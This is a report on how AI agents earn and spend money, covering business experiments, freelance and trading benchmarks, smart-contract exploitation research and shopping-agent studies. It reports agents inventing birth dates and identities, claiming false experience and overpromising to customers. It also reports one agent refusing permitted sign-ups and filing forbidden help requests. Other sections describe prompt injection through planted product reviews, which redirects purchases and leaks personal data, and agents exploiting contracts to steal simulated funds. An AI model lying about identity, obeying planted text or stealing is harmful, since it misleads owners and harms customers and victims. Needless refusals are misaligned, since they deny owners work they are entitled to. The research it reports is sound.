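All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, which charge a business when somebody clicks on its advertisement. Fable sold something to 1.7 percent of the people who clicked, while Faisal gives about 4 percent as typical for businesses that people run. This difference has a large effect on profit, because

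cost of winning a customer = cost per click ÷ share of clicks that lead to a sale

Fable made eleven sales at a 1.7 percent conversion rate, which implies about 650 clicks. Its revenue and losses together imply that it spent about $1,710. If it spent all of that on ads, each click cost about $2.64 and each customer about $156, but the average customer paid only $63. At a 4 percent conversion rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, almost enough to break even.

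This estimate is rough, because some of the money must have gone on other things and further orders would have cost something to fulfil. It lends some support to Andon Labs' conclusion, as Faisal reports it, that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. The funeral business was much further from a profit than the others. It spent about $841 to win two customers and accounts for half of Fable's total loss.

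### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Every business lost money, and Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. A model that spent nothing from its five bank accounts would have lost nothing and ranked above Astra.

Andon Labs said that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." The other two models' losses suggest that the calculation was right, at least over 77 hours. But according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Andon Labs thought Astra reached its conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

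Whether this was good judgment depends on what the owner wants. An owner who needed the $1,000 back in three days would prefer Astra, but one who hoped to build a business would probably prefer Fable. Fable lost an extra $113 per business but showed that builders will buy energy reports from a website they have never heard of. Ranking by profit after three days does not account for the value of that knowledge.

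Astra's lack of sales is also only weak evidence that it sells badly. It spent about $325 on advertising across the five businesses. At Fable's cost per customer, that would have brought in about two sales, so Astra could easily have made none by chance. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, held the record on Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, where customers turn up without advertising.

### Terms of service, birth dates and requests for help

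The three models also differed in how far they would go to get past a form or a rule, which affected how much they could do without human help.

Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. It filed 21 requests for human help, although the test ruled this out. It interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including an actor who plays Santa and was available within the time allowed. Neon completed tasks that the other two models passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity."

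Astra's concern about the terms of service was reasonable, because the law on what an agent may agree to is unsettled. But almost every online service has such terms, so an agent that never accepts them can hardly run an online business. The owner could solve this by stating in advance which kinds of terms the agent may accept. With that permission, Astra might have done much more, so its result reflects what it believed it was allowed to do as well as its skill.

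Neon's independence looks less impressive because in two cases it avoided asking for help by lying about a birth date. A test that only counted requests for help would rank it above Fable. A business owner might not find out about the lie until the service checked the account's details and closed the account, perhaps with customers' money in it.

Two forms are too few to show how any of these models usually behaves. A model that is honest about its identity may also not be honest about other things. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that refused to invent a birth date, readily joined price-fixing cartels in simulations. However, its simulated rivals were other agents, and a model may treat a real sign-up form more seriously.

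### Finding customers or making products

In most of these experiments, the agents had a working product before they had a customer. GutCheck was already in the app store. Qwen's code audits worked well enough for one programmer to recommend them publicly, although the programmer received a free audit in return. Fable's energy reports found four buyers in three days, but the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second test had only 11 visitors between them. Even if 4 percent of visitors normally bought something, there would be about a 64 percent chance that none of the 11 did (0.96¹¹). The lack of sales is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of what the agents offered.

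Those agents finished with more than four-fifths of their cash, so money was not their main constraint, but they did not use it to gain an audience. In MMM-Bench, where the agents managed to run Google Ads, strangers found their websites and some bought from them. An agent that can place ads can reach people without depending on a forum's moderators or on a reputation it hasn't had time to build, though it still has to earn more from each customer than the ads cost.

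It is unclear whether the ban on cold outreach explains the poor sales in MMM-Bench. Many human businesses find their first customers by writing to them, but Bottleneck Labs' agents were free to do this and their thousands of emails produced no sales. Those emails were mostly bad, though. A person selling code audits might write to ten companies, mention a specific fault in each one's software and follow up by phone. The results don't show whether careful outreach like this would work for an agent.

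The short runs are a bigger problem for any firm conclusion. Many sound businesses sell nothing in their first three days. A new website takes time to appear in search results, customers need time to recommend it, and an advertiser learns from early results which ads to stop. Starting costs are also large compared with the revenue from only two or three sales. Fable's losses might have shrunk over several months as it dropped the funeral programmes and put more into energy reports. They might also have grown, because Christmas was approaching and demand for Santa-themed products would collapse afterwards.

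More time helps only if the agent uses it well. The Bottleneck Labs agents were idle for most of their 72 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol spent its final hours on GutCheck cutting the price of an app that hardly anyone had seen. Project Vend improved over months, but people kept giving the agent better tools and instructions during that time, so its results don't show that an agent left alone would have found the same improvements.

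MMM-Bench also has only five businesses per model, too few to separate second place from third when one bad business accounts for so much of Fable's loss. The difference in sales is harder to attribute to luck, since four of Fable's five businesses sold something, compared with one of the other ten. How much each model advertised may explain some of that difference, but Neon spent about $1,410 in total, not far below Fable, and made only one sale.

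Choosing the wrong product can also look like a failure to find customers. When only 1.7 percent of the people who click on an ad buy something, the ad may be reaching the wrong people, the website may look untrustworthy, or the product may not be worth its price. Only the first is purely a problem of finding customers. Andon Labs also told the agents not to sell anything a chatbot could provide, which excluded much of what a language model can make most easily. That rule reflects real market conditions, because an agent that sells résumé writing has to compete with free chatbots that do the same.

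The evidence suggests that agents can produce something saleable and put it online within hours or days, but are much worse at choosing something strangers want and at reaching those customers for less than the product earns. An experimenter could separate these two weaknesses by having a skilled human marketer sell the agents' products and having the agents sell products that already sell well. If the marketer made a profit and the agents did not, the main obstacle would be finding customers, but if the marketer also failed, the agents would first need to choose better products.

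## Freelance work, trading, gifts and theft as sources of money

An agent that can't find buyers for its own products might do better at freelance work, where clients have already decided to buy something. On platforms such as Upwork, clients post a description of the work and a budget, then choose among the applicants. Trading, asking for gifts and stealing don't require customers.

### Freelance work that a client would accept

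The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an agent can do a freelancer's job. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Each project consists of the brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few cost far more, which raises the average to about $633.

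The agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three grades:

1. It is worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

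The automation rate is the share of projects that score a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so evaluators now judge the work as a whole. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three people grade each project and the majority decides, with 94.4 percent agreement.

Evaluators judge the agent's work in place of the client, who never sees it. They may be stricter than a real client because they can compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client would not have. A real client might also ask for changes, which would give the agent a second chance.

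| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest scores, which come from Anthropic's comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. Fable 5.2 scored about 41 percent, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. The margin of error is roughly six points, so sampling error does not explain its lead.

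The scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because agents were given more help. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. A business that wanted good work would probably provide similar help, so the later scores are a fairer guide to what agents can do. But the rise in scores exaggerates how fast the models improved.

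The second agent was useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one of those projects, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A client might pay after seeing the picture, then ask for a refund after opening the model.

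An agent can't solve this problem by taking only small jobs, because success rates in the July tests did not fall as projects got longer. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours. An agent would do better to specialise, because successes in the first tests clustered in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

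RLI leaves out work that involves direct contact with the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because its tasks are so self-contained, even a high score would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession. A more recent test supports their view. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But a freelancer can earn a living from self-contained jobs without meeting that standard.

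### Winning the client and getting paid

Qu and colleagues cite RLI as a demonstration of agents completing projects on Upwork. In fact the agents redid finished projects from Upwork, and never had to apply for a job or collect a payment. A real freelancer's expected profit from one application is

expected profit = P(hired) × [P(accepted and paid) × fee − cost of the work] − cost of applying

Suppose an agent wins 2 percent of the jobs it applies for, each paying $200. It completes 41 percent of the jobs it wins acceptably and is paid for 90 percent of those, and each job it attempts costs $50 to run. It would make about 48 cents per application, before the platform's commission and the cost of applying. Only the 41 percent comes from a test, and the other figures are assumptions. If each attempt cost $75 instead, the agent would lose money on average on the jobs it won.

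Changes in the freelance market both help and hurt a newcomer. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent worse at predicting who got hired after ChatGPT appeared. The hourly rate became a better predictor, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. These changes suit an agent, which has no job history but can charge very little.

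However, the jobs that are easiest for a newcomer to win are becoming scarcer. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork said AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, and that the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the market as a whole. The article attributes this to clients doing these jobs themselves with ChatGPT or a similar tool. An agent looking for $200 jobs is therefore competing with a chatbot that its potential clients may already pay for.

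The remaining work may pay better but be harder to get. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. In one part of that market, generative AI and creative production, however, Huxiu reports that contracts grew by 90 percent in a year but the average income from each fell by 13 percent. Clients also asked for expert-level experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects, and a new account has no work history to prove it.

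An agent also faces identity checks when it tries to get paid for freelance work. Upwork can require freelancers to show a government identity document and appear on video, so an agent would normally need a human to provide an account. The client then has to approve the work, and a new account may face the usual payout delay.

Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a small experiment with two runs, in which an agent was told to make money "by any means necessary" or "die" when it used up its tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Another language model simulated the internet, so no real company was involved. Neither agent earned anything. The one with a budget of a million tokens submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, but nobody approved them. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job by claiming experience it could not support. When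 a work platform asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birth date, address and phone number.

The other agent, which believed it had only 10,000 tokens, refused to cheat and nearly ran out. Two runs are too few to tell whether the budget caused the difference. Both agents also suspected that the internet was simulated, so the same model might not treat a real company the way it did in the test.

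An agent can earn money without clients by publishing its own writing and collecting a share of the platform's revenue. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. If the agent ran all week at a cost of a dollar an hour, its profit would be about $32. This is one person's report, and a platform could end the income at any time by removing machine-written posts.

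### Trading with real money

A trading agent needs an account, some starting money and permission to place orders. It doesn't have to persuade anyone to hire it, and any profit appears in its account as soon as it closes a trade.

In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena to test whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models each received $10,000 of real money and traded without human intervention, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025). They traded perpetual contracts, which track the price of a cryptocurrency without requiring the trader to own it. A trader can bet that the price will fall, or borrow to make a larger bet. If the bet is ten times the trader's stake, a 10 percent move in the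 wrong direction wipes out the stake.

The first season ended after a little over two weeks. The table gives the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and the return each implies.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
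| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost $17,702 of their $60,000, or almost 30 percent. Bitcoin traded at roughly $107,000 at both the start and the end of the season, so someone who bought and held it would have roughly broken even. Two models did better than that, and four did far worse.

A second round, Season 1.5, put $320,000 into several competitions and added two models and American shares, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. An unreleased version of Grok won, making about 12 percent on average over roughly two weeks, while the broad American stock market rose by a few percent. Grok 4 had lost more than half of its money only weeks before. The new version may have been a better trader, but luck could also explain such a large reversal.

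Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. In one test, 21 models managed portfolios for 50 days using live prices from American shares and the prediction market Polymarket. Some models used new information effectively, but the models that people rated highest as chatbots did not necessarily trade best. Models may therefore improve in general without improving equally at trading.

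### Why a short winning run proves little

DeepSeek was up by more than 35 percent in the opening days of Alpha Arena and finished up by 5 percent. To see how easily luck can produce such results, imagine a trader with no skill whose account typically rises or falls by 5 percent a day, which is plausible with borrowed money. Daily gains and losses partly cancel out, so the typical movement over 17 days is

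5% × √17 ≈ 21%

Qwen's 22 percent gain is about that size. One such trader has roughly a 16 percent chance of gaining at least 21 percent. With six independent traders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65 percent, so the winner of such a contest will often have won by luck.

A reliable test would take much longer. If S is a trader's average yearly return above that of simply holding the assets, divided by how much that extra return typically varies from year to year, then the time needed to distinguish skill from luck is roughly

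years needed ≈ (2 ÷ S)²

Even with an S of 1, which would be very good, the test would take about four years, and AI companies replace their models long before that. Running a hundred copies at once would help less than it seems, because copies of the same model tend to make similar trades and win or lose together.

The large losses are slightly more informative than the gains. Four of the six models lost at least 42 percent in about two weeks, which suggests that they took far too much risk, however well they could predict prices. But these models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's agents would trade.

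Even a skilled trader needs capital. An agent that beat the market by five percentage points a year would make an extra $500 on $10,000, but running it continuously at a dollar an hour would cost $8,760 a year. It would need about $175,000 in capital to cover that cost from its advantage alone, so trading looks more promising for an agent with a wealthy principal than for one starting from nothing.

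### What people did for Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent to become rich, did so mainly through gifts. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 by fine-tuning an open-weight model, partly on conversations between chatbots about internet jokes and religion. It posted on Twitter that it wanted money and freedom. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin.

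In October 2024 an anonymous person created a crypto token called GOAT, named after a joke Truth Terminal often made. The agent endorsed the token, people sent tokens to its wallet, and speculators pushed up the price. Within weeks the wallet was worth more than $1 million on paper. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion in November, then fell by more than 90 percent.

The agent wrote the posts that attracted the attention, but people did nearly everything else. Ayrey trained it, reviewed its posts before they went out and controlled the wallet. A stranger created the token, and other strangers bought it. Novelty also mattered, since a millionaire chatbot was news in 2024. Once many agents have asked for Bitcoin, another that does so will probably get less than Andreessen gave.

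Nobody can calculate an expected income from this case, because there are few records of agents that asked for money and received nothing. The AI Village agents' charity appeals raised about $2,000 with help from the public. That may be closer to what an ordinary agent could expect, though donors may give more to a charity than to an AI agent.

The paper value of a token also overstates what its holder can spend. Many new tokens trade against a pool that contains both the token and ordinary cryptocurrency. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, someone who sells q tokens receives, before fees,

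proceeds = y × q ÷ (x + q)

Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million, which makes the price 10 cents. An agent with another 10 million tokens appears to have $1 million, but if it sold them all, it would receive $500,000 and drive the price down to 2.5 cents. Other holders might notice the sale and rush to sell as well.

### Theft from smart contracts

Some smart contracts have flaws that let an outsider take the funds they hold. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether agents could exploit such flaws. The researchers tested the agents only on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money.

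The researchers first tested ten models on 405 contracts that criminals had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models succeeded against 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. That total is a poor estimate of what the agents could steal, because the models may have read about many of the attacks in their training data. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that criminals had exploited after March 2025, mostly too late for the models to have read about them. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded against 19, worth up to $4.6 million.

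Both sets consist of contracts with a known flaw, whereas a thief has to find one. So the researchers also had agents search 2,849 recently launched contracts in which nobody had reported a flaw. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two exploitable contracts, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, which works out as follows:

| GPT-5's search | Per contract searched | Per flaw found |
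|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the model | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $0.08 | $109 |

The total profit was only $218, and it depended on two finds. If the agent had missed either one, the search would have lost money. The researchers took the result as proof that profitable theft by agents was technically possible. That conclusion is fair, but the result shouldn't be used to forecast income.

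A real thief would also face obstacles that the simulation left out. Somebody else may find the flaw first, and a freeze or an exchange's identity check may keep the thief from spending the money. But a criminal would look for contracts that hold a lot of money, so the average takings could be much higher.

Agents have become more skilled since then. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which tests agents on serious flaws from past security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in about 72 percent of the exploitation tasks, compared with about 32 percent for GPT-5, released roughly six months earlier. But auditors had already found these flaws, so the results don't change the estimate of profit from searching unexamined contracts.

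### Comparing the four sources

| Source | What tests or cases found | Need for identity | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | 41.3% of projects acceptable, but no measure of real income | Usually needed on large platforms | Legal if the account and claims are honest |
| Trading | Average loss of almost 30% in Alpha Arena's first season | Needed at banks and brokers, but not at some crypto exchanges | Legal within market rules |
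| Gifts and tokens | One wallet worth over $1 million on paper | Not needed to receive cryptocurrency | Gifts are legal, but promoting a token may break financial law |
| Theft | $1.30 in simulated takings per contract searched, at a cost of $1.22 | Not needed to take funds, but often needed to cash out | Criminal |

Freelance work has the best prospects for an agent with an honest principal. The principal can supply the identity and talk to clients, while the agent does the project work, which it has become much better at. If Fable 5.2 succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its work would be worth about $261 on an average RLI project (41.3 percent of $633) and $83 on the median one, before the cost of running it.

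An agent with no identity has worse options. It can receive gifts and trade cryptocurrency with only a wallet, but gifts depend on other people's generosity and trading needs capital it may not have. Theft requires neither a reputation nor a client, so the rules that keep agents out of paid work do less to deter it, at least until the agent tries to convert what it stole into ordinary money.

Cheaper models would affect income from freelance work and theft differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price along with a better model. Lower prices reduce a freelance agent's costs, but its clients can use the same model to do the work themselves, so fees would probably fall too. Cheaper models don't reduce the amount of money a theft victim has. If GPT-5's search of smart contracts had cost half as much, its profit would have risen from $218 to about $1,956.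 However, smart contract developers can also search their contracts at the lower price, before the contracts hold any money.

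## How well agents buy goods and services

One agent had no trouble paying for a dozen eggs, but it overpaid, spending $31. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions.

A purchase can go wrong at any of seven steps:

1. Stating the need: the buyer leaves out something the agent has to know.
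2. Searching: the agent misses good offers.
3. Comparing: it picks a worse or more expensive product than it could have had.
4. Negotiating: it pays more than the seller would have accepted.
5. Checking the seller: it trusts a fraudster.
6. Confirming delivery: it doesn't notice that the product is late, faulty or missing.
7. Disputing: it misses the refund deadline or has kept no evidence.

Short instructions can leave out important details. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, after an interview of less than ten minutes about what he wanted. Searching is also difficult, partly because many shops block agents. In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), the technology researcher Matt Maher says it is difficult to get an agent to complete a purchase because of retailers' blocks, security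 protocols and a lack of standards.

Most experiments end when the agent pays, so there is little evidence about how agents handle delivery and disputes. An agent can test a web service by logging in, but it needs a person to tell it whether a sofa arrived damaged.

### Taking the first offer

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, sent questions to restaurants, received offers and paid for one. Each purchase scored

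utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable order at that price scores $40 − $20 = $20, while the same order from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores $0 − $20 = −$20.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred cut the total by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4 percent for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

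The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. Software can usually wait a minute for a second quote, so it makes sense to take the first acceptable offer only when a delay would do harm. The program around the model could make the agent wait by blocking payment until it has collected three offers.

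### Position, badges and price

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied how agents compare products. They showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

All three models preferred the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often near the middle of the top row. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the top row and to the logarithm of the price, so it is possible to express the first effect in terms of the second. For Claude Sonnet 4,

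price multiple = exp(top-row effect ÷ price effect) = exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 2.1

The agent would therefore choose a product equally often if it cost about 2.1 times as much in the top row as in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the price in the top row could be only 17 percent higher. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it.

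A shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. Agents also missed small savings. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. Sellers can take advantage of these habits. When a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying.

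More capable models choose more consistently, but they don't all choose the same things. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in two orders. Five small or older models chose the first hotel listed at least 88 percent of the time. Among the others, given the same options, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393.

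Models from the same family also differed in how much they would pay for better reviews. At a price of about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for an extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano $500 more. A company that switched to the smallest version to save on inference could end up spending more on hotels. A traveller who cares about the difference needs to state a preference, though none of these trade-offs is wrong in itself.

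### Bargaining with a stronger or weaker model

In Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade. Anthropic then gave each agent $100 to spend and let them negotiate without human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

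Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so people with the weaker model lost about 12 or 13 percent per deal. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

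The employees didn't notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, at least 17 would have favoured Opus about 17 percent of the time. Someone who sees only the final price has little to compare it with, so a person with a weaker agent could keep losing money without looking for a better one.

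*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models, especially smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini, sometimes made irrational concessions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but often failed to use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the outcome.

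Agents can also bargain for too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared them with an ideal bargainer in simulated supply contracts. When the seller made the first offer, the agents closed 99.4 percent of deals but took about three rounds, twice as many as the ideal bargainer. They achieved 96 percent of the possible value before subtracting the cost of delay, but only 66 percent after subtracting it, compared with 93 percent for the ideal bargainer.

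A buyer with a weaker model might try making the first offer, since buyers who did this in the MERIT tests paid less for a camera on average. But in Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid. Getting quotes from several sellers is probably more reliable, because the agent has to compare prices instead of persuading a seller. Most shops have fixed prices, so poor bargaining matters mainly for used goods, freelance work and business contracts.

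### Instructions in a seller's text

A shopping agent reads product descriptions and reviews written by sellers and strangers. The model receives this text together with its owner's request, and it cannot reliably treat only the request as instructions and the rest as information. An attacker can therefore put a command in a product review, and the agent may obey it. This attack is called prompt injection.

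Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, planted commands in the reviews, ratings and product details of a working test shop. They tested two browser agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted commands succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Some made the agent buy unwanted goods or change an order, and others made it reveal personal details. Attacks on the customer worked about half the time and mostly left the original task intact, so a customer who receives the right order has no reason to suspect that the agent also gave away their address.

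Planted text can influence what an agent buys without containing a command. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), planted claims such as "Premium lasts 3× longer" led an agent that was supposed to be frugal to buy a $49.99 item when the cheapest option cost about $14.

Models differ widely in how well they resist manipulation. In Magentic Marketplace, fake awards, invented reviews and planted commands had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the commands often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. A signed mandate offers limited protection, because a seller can influence the agent's choice before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes such an attack on AP2, which uses a hidden command to rank the seller's product first. The signatures remain valid even though the mandate covers the wrong product.

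### Fake shops

Some sellers are entirely fraudulent. After the British retailer Russell & Bromley stopped operating as a separate business in January 2026, scammers set up copies of its website. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*, ChatGPT led some shoppers to cloned stores like these, and people who placed orders lost money and exposed their payment details.

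In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites on their own computers and sent agents to them with ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. Every site showed a warning sign before the agent had to pay or hand over information. They also asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, and included 53 honest sites to measure false alarms. The table gives results for four of the six models, in percent.

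| Model | Scam sites that deceived the agent | Scam sites recognised when asked | Honest sites called scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 88 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 99 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35 | 98 | 6 |

The agents often knew enough to spot the fraud but paid anyway. Some noted a suspicious condition and then treated the user's request as permission to accept it. One transferred a $150 deposit to a private owner even though, according to the site, the deposit would not count towards the rental. Agents went ahead on 28 percent of the sites that requested a payment, but less often on those that requested login or wallet details.

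These rates apply only once an agent has reached a scam site, so they don't measure how often an ordinary purchase ends in fraud. The test also left out several companies' strongest models, which may do better. In a separate test, nine models bought an obviously fake deal on 37 percent of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips, although Claude Opus never did (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*).

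Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions made the agents in ScamWorld harder to deceive, but they also completed fewer purchases on honest sites. Another defence would be to ask a model whether the site is a scam just before paying. The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 purchases lead to a scam site. With DeepSeek's detection and false-alarm rates, the check would flag nearly all 10, along with about 600 purchases from honest shops. Those false alarms might be acceptable if the agent could easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

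### What a $100 limit would and wouldn't prevent

Suppose a small firm asks its agent to buy a month of a service that alerts the firm when its website goes down. A suitable plan costs $29. The firm could give the agent a card with a total limit of $100, require a person's approval for payments above $50, allow only approved sellers, or issue a card that works once. The table shows whether each safeguard would prevent a problem if used alone.

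| Problem | $100 total limit | Approval above $50 | Approved sellers only | Single-use card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a $79 plan that the firm doesn't need | No | Yes, if the approver checks cheaper plans | No | No |
| The "$29 a month" plan charges $348 for a year in advance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A fake shop takes $29 | No, but later losses can't exceed $71 | No | Yes | No, but it blocks a second charge |
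| The plan renews every month | Only at the third renewal | No | No | Yes |
| A planted review makes the agent reveal a password | No | No | Not if the review is on an approved site | No |

The first four problems call for different safeguards, so the firm would do best to combine them. None of these safeguards reliably protects the password, so the firm should keep it where the agent can't read it. To check that the service works, the agent could take a test page offline and see whether an alert arrives. If it doesn't, the agent could ask for a refund while the seller still allows one.

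Approval takes somebody's time, so the threshold matters. Checking a purchase is worthwhile when

chance of a bad purchase × share of bad purchases the person catches × price > cost of checking

If 2 percent of an agent's purchases were bad, each bad purchase wasted its whole price, and a person who caught 80 percent of them spent $1 worth of time on each check, checking would save money on purchases above $62.50. A lower threshold would catch more fraud, but people who approve dozens of small payments a day may stop reading them. A dishonest seller who learned that a firm's threshold was $50 could charge $49 to avoid the check.

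## Renting computers and paying for itself

Most of what an agent buys is for its principal, but the agent's own program runs on the compute it buys. An agent that earned enough to pay for its machine and its model would no longer need anyone else to cover its bills. If it earned more, it could rent a second machine and start a copy of itself.

### Where compute is for rent

AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Companies and individuals rent out GPUs by the hour, and their requirements for new customers vary a good deal.

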